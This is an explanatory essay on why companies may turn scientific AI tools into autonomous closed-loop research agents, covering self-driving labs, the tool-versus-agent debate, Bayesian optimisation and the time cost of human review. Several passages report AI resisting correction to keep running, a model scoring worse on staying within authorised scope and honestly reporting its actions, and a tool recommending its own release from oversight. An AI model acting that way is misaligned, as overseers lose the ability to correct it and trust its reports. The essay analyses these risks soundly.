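# Competitive pressure to turn scientific AI tools into autonomous research agents

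## What it means to confine a scientific AI to being a tool

Scientists now use AI in two rather different ways. A chemist can ask a model how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, read the answer, and decide alone what to do next. A laboratory can also give a system a goal, such as finding a molecule that binds more tightly, and let it choose candidates, direct robots to make and measure them, and use the results to pick the next candidates.

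Some people who fear advanced AI hope that scientists can get most of what they want from systems that only answer questions. In 2024, Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, told an audience that "tool AI" could help cure diseases and address climate change, and that smarter-than-human general AI was "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an online essay, describes a similar approach in more detail. Biologists and chemists would get powerful AI but continue to direct research themselves, and developers would not build systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. The chapter concedes that cures would then take longer, and calls the delay "a real cost".

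If an agent finds drugs faster than a chemist using a tool, a company that stays with the tool will fall behind any rival that switches, and a government's laboratories may fall behind in the same way. Confining scientific AI to being a tool therefore works only if the people who use it accept the limits and keep accepting them while their competitors are tempted to drop them.

Safety researchers worry about goal-pursuing systems for two reasons. Nobody yet knows how to specify a goal so completely that every effective way of reaching it is acceptable, and training can leave a system with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. If a system only answers questions, such an error produces a bad answer, which a person can read before anything happens. An agent acts on the error, perhaps for many steps. Because most goals are easier to reach for a system that keeps running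 and retains its access, a capable agent might also come to resist correction. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that experts disagree widely about such a loss of control, with some calling it implausible and others likely enough to matter. Smaller failures have already occurred. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests of behaviour that anyone supervising an agent depends on. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, described the tests as concerning whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it had taken.

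A *tool* is an AI system that returns an answer, prediction or design when someone asks, and takes no further action. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out its own actions. *Confinement* means limiting a scientific AI to bounded questions and leaving the choice of goals, experiments and actions to people.

Keep The Future Human uses "Tool AI" more loosely, to mean a system under meaningful human control. A system can meet this test by leaving the important decisions to people or, to the extent that it acts autonomously, by having a guaranteed limit on how far its actions can reach, ideally with a proven failure probability. A robotic laboratory that ran all night within a proven boundary might qualify, but it is an agent under the stricter definition. The stricter definition suits a question about competition because a hurried company would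 want to remove the person between the steps, with or without such a boundary.

### The research cycle and the closed loop

Drug and materials researchers work in a *design-make-test-analyse cycle*. They propose a candidate, make it, measure it, and use the results to decide what to propose next. Robots and programmable instruments now do much of the making and testing, but the step from analysis back to design has been harder to automate. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* that this step still needs a human in every round. Someone has to compare the new results with the old ones, notice when an odd value comes from a failed sample transfer rather than the chemistry, consider what the budget allows, and choose what to try next.

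Often that person's approval is also a *review step*, a point at which work waits until somebody has checked it. If the laboratory removes the wait and lets each result determine the next experiment without human intervention, the cycle becomes a *closed loop*. A *self-driving laboratory* is a robotic laboratory that runs as a closed loop, with software choosing the experiments.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, illustrates this. Scientific American's 2026 feature *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the lab after midnight, when it is empty. Robots mix and bake powders, scan the products with X-rays and test some of them as battery materials, and each result feeds the next experiment. If a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the work halts and an alert wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed and checks the laboratory's cameras. People still decide the direction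 of the research but have no part in the individual choices made overnight.

A laboratory needs more than robots to be self-driving. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a 2026 review, says that people often conflate automation with autonomy. A machine that works through a thousand samples in an order someone set beforehand is automated. Autonomy begins when software chooses each successive experiment to pursue a goal the user has set. *End-to-end autonomous research* means that AI goes all the way from question to tested result, with no person making decisions between the steps.

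*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) nearly defines confinement in a remark about this loop: "Any break in that loop returns the system to the status of a tool." Ross King, who has built robot scientists since the early 2000s, regards such breaks as engineering problems to overcome, while advocates of confinement would introduce them deliberately.

### Four separate limits

A laboratory can limit an AI's autonomy at several points in the research loop, and it can give up one limit while keeping others. Four of these limits concern who sets the question, who picks the next experiment, who carries it out, and how long the system runs before a person checks it.

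*The question* includes the aim, the measure of success and the range of candidates worth considering. People decide all of this for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. King points out that humans define the problem and select the data for such a model, which plays no part in deciding which problem deserves attention. People also set the overall aim for systems that are far more autonomous. But a broad aim contains many smaller questions, such as which hypothesis to pursue, and a system can take these over while its owners truthfully report that they set the goal.

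*The choice of the next experiment* is the judgement that Liu and colleagues place between analysis and design. Researchers can hand it to a simple statistical routine as well as to a language model. Many self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the results so far and picks the next trial by weighing how good its outcome is likely to be against how much information it would provide.

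*The physical work* is the easiest limit to see, but it can mislead. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, split a laboratory workflow into six decisions that people may delegate, and insist that these are not successive levels. A scripted robot can prepare and measure samples while people select the experiments and interpret the data. An optimiser can also select the experiments while a person prepares every sample by hand. So the number of robots in a laboratory doesn't show whether people still make the decisions that matter. Laboratories that delegate those decisions but keep their technicians are quite likely to become more common, since robots are expensive. Alexander Tobias, a specialist in self-driving laboratories, suggested to Pharmaceutical Technology in 2026 that laboratories might do well to adopt more AI while still relying largely on human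 technicians.

*The length of the run* can range from a single answer to weeks of work. Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto measured it in a real campaign, in which an agent controlled an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies the molecules in it. The agent had to find which of several chemicals best drove a dye-making reaction, across 28 small samples. A researcher gave one approval covering the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the number of injections and the samples the agent could use. After that, the agent needed no sign-off for individual measurements. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

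During that campaign, the agent asked to run a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission to act, and the software blocked the request. Once the permission was on, the same agent could run the instrument. Whether a model works as a tool or as an agent can thus depend on a setting in the software around it, and a company could abandon confinement without buying a new model. The agent could not, by design, widen its own limits, but the researcher widened them about twenty minutes after approving the campaign, asking for every sample to be measured and raising the ceiling from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record, outside the approval procedure.

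Xu and colleagues also list two decisions that have no limit of their own in this four-part division, interpreting a measurement and confirming that the evidence supports the claim. The limit on the length of a run affects both, because until someone checks the work, the software bases every new choice on its own interpretation of earlier results, and an early mistake can affect every later choice.

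### The levels of laboratory autonomy

Researchers tend to reduce all this to a single number on a scale they adapted from one for self-driving cars. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (2020) treats the investigator as the driver of a laboratory and borrows the levels that the engineering body SAE International wrote for vehicles. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025), published in *Royal Society Open Science*, sets out a version with five levels.

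At Level 1, machines help with defined tasks such as dispensing liquids or analysing data. At Level 2, software takes over at least one intellectual part of the work, such as predicting a result or writing a protocol. Level 3 is the lowest level that counts as a self-driving laboratory. The system runs the research cycle by itself, applies what it learns in one round to the next, and needs people only when something abnormal happens. A Level 4 system resembles a skilled laboratory assistant. People supply the initial hypotheses, goals and plans, and the system revises the hypotheses as results come in. A Level 5 system would be "a full-fledged (artificially) intelligent research scientist". People would set high-level goals, restock the supplies and receive the findings.

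In terms of the four limits, the big change comes at Level 3, where the machine takes over both the choice of experiment and the physical work, and a run grows from one step to whole cycles. Control over the research question passes to the machine later and in stages. Tobias and Wahab describe a variant of the scale that scores hardware and software separately and distinguishes levels by who sets the search space, meaning the variables and values that are allowed. A person sets it up to Level 4, and the computer sets it at Level 5. They consider software more important for science than hardware, because laboratory robots almost never do anything that a human worker could not.

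In 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet reached Level 5. In March 2026 Tobias told Pharmaceutical Technology that some developers might be approaching it.

King asks researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality and the consequences of failure. This seems right, because a system can be highly autonomous without being high-risk. A routine that adjusts an oven temperature overnight is autonomous, and hardly anyone fears it. Tobias and Wahab judged that most of the software then running self-driving laboratories was specialised in this way and showed no sign of being able to escape its bounds. They also thought that general-purpose models could soon replace it, with a greater risk of straying from the objectives people had set. Developers of general-purpose models have since entered the field. Scientific American reports that in 2026 OpenAI and the laboratory-automation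 company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an OpenAI agent to Ginkgo's robots for a protein-production project that ran to more than 36,000 reactions. Safety is a much greater concern with an arrangement like this than with the oven routine.

### One drug campaign in three versions

Suppose a company has a molecule that blocks a protein involved in some disease, but it binds too weakly and the liver breaks it down too quickly for it to work as a drug. Chemists can alter the molecule at several positions, with many options at each, so there are thousands of possible variants. The team wants one that fixes both problems, but has money to make only a few.

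The company could use a *predictor*, a model that only estimates how tightly a variant drawn by a chemist will bind. The chemist decides which variants are worth making. The company then makes and tests them in its own laboratory or hires a *contract research organisation*, a firm that does laboratory or clinical work for drug makers for a fee.

An *assistant* also reads the results of earlier rounds and proposes the next batch, perhaps twenty molecules with a reason for each. A chemist strikes some out, adds others and approves the list before anything else happens.

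In the *closed loop*, the team fixes the protein, the properties it wants, the permitted chemistry and a budget. The software then picks molecules, robots make and test them, and the results determine the next batch. People come back when the budget runs out, when a machine fails, or when they choose to look.

| Limit | Predictor | Assistant | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | People | People | People |
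| Who picks the next experiment | Chemists | Chemists, from the system's proposals | Software |
| Who carries it out | Laboratory staff | Laboratory staff | Robots under software control |
| How long the system runs before a person looks | One prediction | One batch | Many cycles |

The predictor and the assistant are both tools that stay within all four limits, but they leave the choice of experiment to the chemist in different ways. The chemist has to think of the candidates when using the predictor, but judges a list drawn up by the software when using the assistant. With the assistant, the limit is effective only to the extent that the chemist is willing to reject its suggestions. Tobias and Wahab's scale does not distinguish between the two, since it places both predictive machine learning and proactive help, such as writing protocols, at Level 2.

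The closed-loop system is an agent. People still limit the question it works on, but it chooses the experiments and does the physical work, and the budget caps a run that may last for many cycles. Its level of autonomy depends on the scale used, and on King's it would be Level 3. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) has a category that fits it exactly, "closed-loop bounded autonomy", which it numbers L4. The same scale puts the assistant at L1, "advisory".

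Drug researchers have already built systems close to this. Eve, a robot scientist that King and colleagues presented in 2015, tested part of a library of existing compounds against a malaria enzyme, learned which structures worked, and chose the next compounds to test. Eve did not make new molecules, but MicroCycle, a system that researchers at the drug company Novartis described in 2024, synthesises and purifies new compounds, tests them, analyses the data and selects what to make next. Tobias and Wahab place both systems at Level 4.

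## Why an agent might outperform a tool

A company that replaces its assistant with a closed loop gives up the chemist's approval between batches. It has a reason to do so if an agent gets better results than a chemist using a tool. AI risk researchers have debated since 2012 whether agents outperform people using tools, long before language models could run laboratory instruments.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which assessed a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, which circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best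 one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the alternatives and likely consequences, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, and so could always choose to display the result instead of acting on it. He believed an advanced AI that ran this way could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

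Karnofsky also addressed an objection that is important in science. To score its options well, a system may need new data, and collecting data is an action. He replied that a tool would treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, explain what to collect and why. Over time, people could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. But collecting data in a laboratory means running experiments, so a company could follow this advice exactly and end up with a closed loop.

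Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and should be stopped with security measures. This seems a poor fit for drug research, where a manager with a deadline is more likely to be tempted to drop a review step. Karnofsky later became more worried about advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled thinking that the tool-agent distinction might explain why experts seemed unconcerned, but he later concluded that they had no strong reason for their lack of concern.

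### Branwen's two claims

The fullest reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. One of its examples of a tool is a model that classifies chemical structures as useful drugs or not, while doctors run the trials. Branwen claims that agents will beat such tools because they are better at both acting and learning.

The claim about acting is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process left unchanged limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double its speed. In a laboratory, suppose a chemist's review takes one day of a ten-day cycle. Dropping the review makes the cycle about 11 per cent faster. If better robots then cut the other nine days to one, the review takes up half of a two-day cycle, and dropping it doubles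 the speed. The chemist works as fast as before, but the company now has much more to gain by dropping the review.

Branwen also doubts that people remain useful for checking a program's work. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Branwen grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but argues that buyers will prefer an agent to a tool unless the agent is considerably worse.

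Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had made a related point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky had argued that software naturally takes the form of suggestions to people. Yudkowsky answered that computers reallocate their memory and cars change their fuel mix without asking permission. He thought designers usually leave people out of such decisions because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

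Branwen also argues that a system that can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which data to collect should learn more from the same effort than a system with a fixed data set. He finds such choices at every level of machine learning. A neural network can concentrate on the relevant parts of an input and spend longer on hard cases. Software can pick the most informative training examples, search for better network designs, and choose experiments to run outside the computer. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

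A confined model can do much of what is on this list. It can concentrate on part of a molecule, or compute for longer when the molecule is unusual, and still return one estimate and stop. AlphaGo's practice games also took place inside a computer, where a bad move wasted almost nothing, whereas a chemist's bad guess uses up materials and instrument time. Only the choice of experiments directly affects whether a laboratory needs an agent.

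Branwen offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can decline to act and only give answers, and can do better wherever action helps. Branwen adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to refrain from acting. But the proof compares an agent with a tool on its own, while a drug company would be comparing the agent with a tool and a chemist, who can also run experiments.

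### Choosing the next experiment

*Active learning* is machine learning in which the system selects the data it will learn from. In a laboratory, a statistical model predicts a value for each untested candidate, with a measure of uncertainty, and an *acquisition rule* uses both to score how worthwhile it would be to test that candidate. Bayesian optimisation works this way. Its most common acquisition rule is *expected improvement*, which Frazier (2018) derives in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* from a thought experiment about a team with one trial left.

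Let $f^{*}$ be the best value so far. If the team tests candidate $x$ and measures $f(x)$, it improves on its best by $f(x)-f^{*}$ when that number is positive, and by nothing otherwise. Expected improvement is the average of this gain over all the results the model considers possible, with each weighted by its probability:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x)-f^{*},\,0)\big]$$

When the prediction follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the average has an exact formula, which *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives in this form:

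$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=(\mu(x)-f^{*})\,\Phi(z)+\sigma(x)\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu(x)-f^{*}}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of its bell curve at $z$. The score rises with both the predicted value and the uncertainty. The laboratory tests the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose the drug team measures binding on a scale where each extra point means ten times tighter binding, and its best molecule scores 7.0. Molecule A is a small variation on it, and the model predicts a score of 7.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Molecule B has an unfamiliar core, so the model predicts 6.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0. The expected improvement is 0.14 for A and 0.31 for B, so the rule selects B, which will probably score below 7.0 but could score much higher. A chemist who looked only at the predictions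 would make A.

Now suppose the team can run two experiments, and that another candidate, B2, is closely related to B and has the same prediction and uncertainty. In the model, the two have a correlation of 0.8, so a good result for B raises the prediction for B2. For simplicity, we assume B comes out at either 7.8 or 5.8, with equal chances. The prediction for B2 then moves to 7.6 or 6.0, and its standard deviation falls to 0.6. The table shows the expected improvement from the second experiment.

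| Result for B | Team makes B2 next | Team makes A next |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 5.8 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A team with a fixed plan chooses B2 or A before it knows how B turned out, and can expect at most 0.08 from the second experiment. A team that waits for the result can choose B2 if B did well and A if B did badly, which raises the expected gain to about 0.15, nearly 80 per cent more.

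### What acting adds to a recommendation

The software does not have to act for this calculation to hold. The program can print "B", and a chemist can make the molecule, type in the result and run the program again. The chemist will do the same experiments as a closed loop with the same rule, and learn the same things. The learning advantage therefore comes from choosing each experiment based on earlier results, which a tool can also do if its user follows its advice.

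The chemist adds delay, and how much that matters depends on how often somebody has to look at the results. For example, a reaction might work only above some threshold temperature, which the team knows lies in one of 16 equal intervals. With a fixed plan, the team must test all 15 boundaries between the intervals. If it tests one temperature at a time and halves the range after each result, it needs four tests in four rounds. It could also test three temperatures at once to narrow the range to four intervals, then test the three boundaries between those. That takes six tests but only two rounds. A chemist who looks at the results only once before the end therefore avoids nine of the eleven tests that a fully adaptive search would avoid.

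Mathematicians have found something similar in *bandit problems*, which involve choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and trying to lose as little as possible compared with always picking the best option. In the batched version, each group of trials must be fixed before seeing any of its results. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a proof that, for $T$ trials, a number of batches on the order of $\log\log T$ can achieve the best possible worst-case loss. For a million trials, $\log\log T$ is less than 3, though the number of batches also depends on a constant. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) presents an algorithm for a related problem that needs only three batches to learn as efficiently as possible in the long run.

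Bandit problems are simpler than real research because their options are there from the start, while a chemist may think of a new kind of molecule halfway through a campaign. Still, these results count against the idea that software must act after every measurement to learn well. A person who approves experiments in a few well-chosen batches may learn nearly as much.

The loss can grow when there is a deadline. If a closed loop completes thirty rounds in a month and a team with a daily meeting completes ten, the loop may produce more information even though both use the same rule. The team can make up some of the difference with larger batches, but it then needs more experiments, as in the temperature search, where two rounds took six tests and four rounds took four. This matters most when each experiment is expensive. Frazier describes Bayesian optimisation as suited to problems where one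 trial typically takes hours and the total is limited to a few hundred trials. A five-minute approval adds little to a trial of several hours, but if the trial finishes at midnight and the chemist arrives at nine, the next trial is delayed by nine hours.

An agent could also help if the chemist uses the tool poorly. A chemist who rejects B because its core looks strange would lose the benefit of the expected improvement rule. But the chemist may be right to reject B, for reasons the model doesn't account for. Expected improvement looks only one experiment ahead, so it is optimal only if the next experiment is the last. Frazier notes that planning several experiments ahead is extremely hard to compute. A chemist with a sense of where the project is going could therefore still improve on the rule's choices.

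Review has little value if the chemist can't judge the recommendation. Yudkowsky imagined a system that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, where nobody can verify that the protein will fold correctly. A laboratory can at least make the protein and measure it, but a chemist who approves every proposal without understanding it merely passes instructions to the robots. Branwen raises a similar doubt about Google Maps. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic, and Google then learns from the changed traffic. On this view, a tool whose users always obey it is already close to an agent, and having them review its recommendations slows the work without providing much supervision.

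### A tool that recommends its own release

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *Tools want to become agents* that the pressure could come from the tool's own answers. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, which may be more effective than any of the others. For many goals, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could simply lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

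Some readers objected that a system able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. Others thought a tool would be safe if it had a finite task and an instruction to stop, just as Google Maps doesn't send drivers somewhere they didn't ask to go. The reply, in the discussion below Armstrong's post, was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains.

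If acting is what makes a system an agent, the first objection goes too far, because a system that prints a plan and waits is still a tool, however ambitious the plan. But the objectors were right to distrust talk of a tool "wanting" anything. A program can rank plans by cost without having a motive, and Armstrong's argument doesn't require one. If a manager asks the assistant for the cheapest way to finish a campaign, "connect this software to the robots and stop the daily approvals" may be the correct answer, and a human consultant might give it too. A predictor cannot produce that answer because it returns only a binding estimate. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to tools that answer broad planning questions, and it adds to Branwen's economic claim that the tool's own output may identify the saving.

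### Bounded services and predictive models

The best-developed opposing position comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler rejects the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with broad goals. He describes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component. Some of these services develop new ones. Together they could eventually do everything people want from a general agent, without any single system needing to pursue an open-ended goal.

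Drexler uses biomedical research as a test case. Earlier writers had warned that an agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler finds it hard to imagine that developers would treat cancer research as one task for one system. Developing even one treatment or diagnostic test takes many kinds of expertise. Separate systems could automate each part, and other systems could help coordinate the work. People would still oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. Laws and institutional rules require this, so Drexler considers human oversight "part of the task".

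He also denies that competition would force people to give up the important decisions. He accepts that AI may take over what he calls tactical choices, where speed is often critical. In strategic planning, however, quality matters more than speed, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options, which they can scan quickly when time is short. He expects senior decision makers to keep this authority unless somebody forces them out.

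Drexler's argument defends some limits on autonomy much better than others. His services include stable agents that perform one task, and a robotic laboratory that picks its own molecules within a fixed budget could be one of them. Choosing the next molecule looks like a tactical decision, while choosing which disease to treat or deciding that a compound is ready for patients looks like a strategic one. So even if Drexler is right about everything, chemists would still lose their role in choosing molecules between batches.

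In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) and the discussion that followed, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, separated a model's intelligence from its agency. He accepted that people would build agents, and he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. But he argued that most of a model's capability comes from training it to predict existing data. For chatbots of the time, he put this stage at 99.9 per cent of the computation, with a small amount of further work to make the predictor hold a conversation or take actions. Training on that scale would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward at every step. He therefore expected tools and agents to specialise rather than compete, with large predictive models doing most of the intellectual work.

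Laboratory work gives this view some support. When each result takes hours, a few hundred experiments cannot teach a model chemistry from nothing, so most of its knowledge has to come from existing data. But if the layer that turns a predictor into an agent takes only a thousandth of the computation, as Barak's figure implies, then confining AI to prediction would offer little protection. Any competitor with a good predictor could add the layer with little extra computation, and an agent can also use narrow predictors that other people have built. The figure also dates from 2023, and developers have since worked hard on the agent layer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models become more agent-like as developers train them to be more effective, and notes that AI companies pursue agents because customers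 and investors want them.

### What the arguments assume about laboratories

Drexler's services can match a general agent only if research divides into parts whose results a person or another system can judge separately. Much of drug development divides this way, since one specialist team hands a compound to the next. Research is harder to divide when something unexpected happens. An odd measurement may make sense only to someone who knows how a robot prepared the sample, and a service that receives only the number lacks that information. A single agent that followed the sample from start to finish would have an advantage in interpreting the measurement.

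Barak's position is strongest where existing data cover the problem. AlphaFold could learn from decades of published protein structures, and its users gain a great deal without letting it run anything. For a new class of molecule there may be almost no data, and even a very large predictive model will be uncertain. Choosing the right experiment is most valuable in such cases, though a person can still approve it.

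Branwen's learning claim favours an agent over a tool and its user only if research needs many quick rounds, or if people often override good recommendations for bad reasons. It also assumes a goal that a machine can measure. Binding strength is easy to score, but a team may not know at the outset which side effects matter. The economic claim holds only if human work takes up a substantial part of the cycle and mistakes cost less than the saved time is worth. Both claims are stronger for an instrument that finishes a sample every twenty minutes through the night than for an experiment on cells that take two weeks to grow, which leaves a chemist plenty of time to consider the next step.

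## What removing people from the research loop saves

Suppose the company with the weakly binding molecule needs ten days for one cycle. Its chemists spend two days analysing the last batch and designing the next, the new batch waits a day and a half for approval, and making and testing the molecules takes six and a half days. Real laboratories differ widely, but these illustrative figures show how much a company could gain by taking its chemists out of the cycle.

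If software did the analysis and design almost instantly and nobody had to approve the result, the cycle would be 3.5 days shorter and run about 1.5 times as fast. If the company had already bought better robots that did the physical work in one day, the cycle would take 4.5 days with the chemists and one day without them, so removing them would make it 4.5 times as fast.

Both results follow from Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that Branwen applied to tools and agents. If a change eliminates a share $p$ of the time a process takes, the process becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as fast. The human steps, including the wait, take up 35 per cent of the slow cycle and 78 per cent of the fast one:

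$$\frac{1}{1-0.35}\approx 1.5,\qquad \frac{1}{1-0.78}\approx 4.5$$

The law also limits the gain from faster robots. If the human steps still take 3.5 days, even instant physical work would make the ten-day cycle only 2.9 times as fast. Once the company's robots can do the physical work in one day, they will be idle for 3.5 days of every 4.5-day cycle, and managers will probably question the idle time.

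### The price of a half-day review

When the company removes the chemists, software takes over the analysis and design, and the company also stops requiring approval. It could make only the first change by using the assistant from the earlier example, which drafts each batch for a chemist to review. If the review takes half a day, including any wait, the cycle times are as follows.

| Arrangement | Physical work takes 6.5 days | Physical work takes 1 day |
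|---|---|---|
| Chemists analyse, design and approve | 10 days | 4.5 days |
| Software analyses and designs, a chemist reviews | 7 days | 1.5 days |
| Closed loop | 6.5 days | 1 day |

When the physical work is slow, the assistant saves three of the 3.5 days that a closed loop would save. The review makes each cycle about 8 per cent longer, so the company completes 52 cycles in a year of continuous work instead of 56. When the physical work is fast, the same review makes each cycle 50 per cent longer, and the company completes 243 cycles a year instead of 365. Laboratory automation therefore increases the number of cycles lost to review from 4 to 122 a year, even if the AI gets no better at choosing molecules.

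A company can reduce the time lost to review without dropping the review. If a chemist on call answered within an hour, the review would add only 4 per cent to the one-day loop. A laboratory with several projects can also run one project's batch while another's awaits approval. The robots then lose no time, though each project still finishes later than it would in a closed loop. That delay matters to a company racing a rival to the same target, but it may not matter much to one that wants a steady supply of good molecules.

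### Fewer experiments or shorter cycles

The length of a campaign is the number of cycles multiplied by the length of each. Removing people shortens each cycle, while choosing better experiments, which a tool can help with, reduces the number needed. *You can't skip exploration*, an online essay about research, similarly separates how many experiments a team runs from how much it learns from each one and how well it chooses them.

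For example, suppose the company would need 30 cycles, or 300 days at the slower pace, if its chemists chose every molecule. Software that halved the number of cycles by choosing better molecules would cut this to 105 days with a half-day review and about 98 days in a closed loop, so nearly all of the saving would come from the software rather than from removing the review. With the faster robots, the campaign would fall from 135 days to 22.5 with the review and 15 without it, so the closed loop would have a clearer advantage.

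Most published figures for self-driving laboratories concern the number of experiments. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, surveyed them using the *acceleration factor*, which compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same performance:

$$\mathrm{AF}=\frac{n_{\text{reference}}}{n_{\text{learning}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{learning}}$ is the number of experiments when an algorithm learns from earlier results, and $n_{\text{reference}}$ is the number with a standard method. The reported factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

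In most cases the standard method picked experiments at random. If one candidate in a hundred is good enough, a laboratory that picks at random needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, because $0.99^{69}\approx 0.5$. With an acceleration factor of 6, it would need about 12. But no competent chemist picks at random, so a company that replaced its chemists could not expect to work six times as fast.

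Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues tabulate in their survey come from new physical experiments. Another 19 come from replaying old data, where the algorithm "tests" a candidate by looking up an existing measurement, and the other seven come from computer models. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search for metal films that used a model built from experimental data. In one of the physical comparisons, an algorithm designing tough 3D structures needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times.

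Only two of the 33 factors involve a human, and both are 1.3. One comes from a simulated problem with a single variable, the temperature for making a material. The experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature, and the algorithm needed ten.

A harder problem gave the algorithm a larger advantage. Fifty expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser tried to raise the yield of a reaction with ten dimensions to search. In the first five experiments the chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher than the optimiser's. By the fifteenth experiment the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. But the contest used existing data, so no robot ran a closed loop, and a confined tool could have made the same suggestions. Because the chemists started better, letting them choose the first few experiments might have improved the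 result.

The algorithms' advantage over random search also tends to shrink in long campaigns, because random search catches up once it has covered enough of the possibilities. The advantage peaked at around 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 experiments for a problem with four variables. A laboratory that tests 20 candidates at a time would reach that peak after two to four batches, so a chemist would have very few batches to approve.

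The best-known economic result for Eve, the robot scientist that tested compounds against malaria, also comes from choosing compounds well. *Genesis* (2024) recounts that King's group used econometric modelling to show that Eve's selection of compounds outperformed standard drug screening. A confined program could have produced the same list of compounds.

### Six rounds at Ginkgo

In the protein project at Ginkgo Bioworks, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find the cheapest recipe for producing a standard fluorescent protein (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins outside living cells in a mixture of bacterial extract, DNA and various chemicals. GPT-5 designed plates of reactions, each with four copies of 78 recipes. Robots mixed the ingredients and measured the protein, and the results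 went back to the model for the next round.

The autonomous laboratory tested nearly 30,000 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues believe that work of this scale and speed would have been impossible without the laboratory.

They compared their result with a recipe from another team's paper, but did not report a second campaign in which chemists or an ordinary optimiser designed plates for the same robots. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5's choices and how much from the number of reactions, let alone what removing people contributed.

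People also did a lot between rounds. When copies of the same recipe gave inconsistent results, Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. GPT-5 suggested extra ingredients, and people bought those they could find. Before the fourth round, the team switched to a different DNA template and improved how it prepared the bacterial extract. It also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper containing the rival recipe. Performance then jumped, but because the team made all these changes at once, nobody can tell which mattered most.

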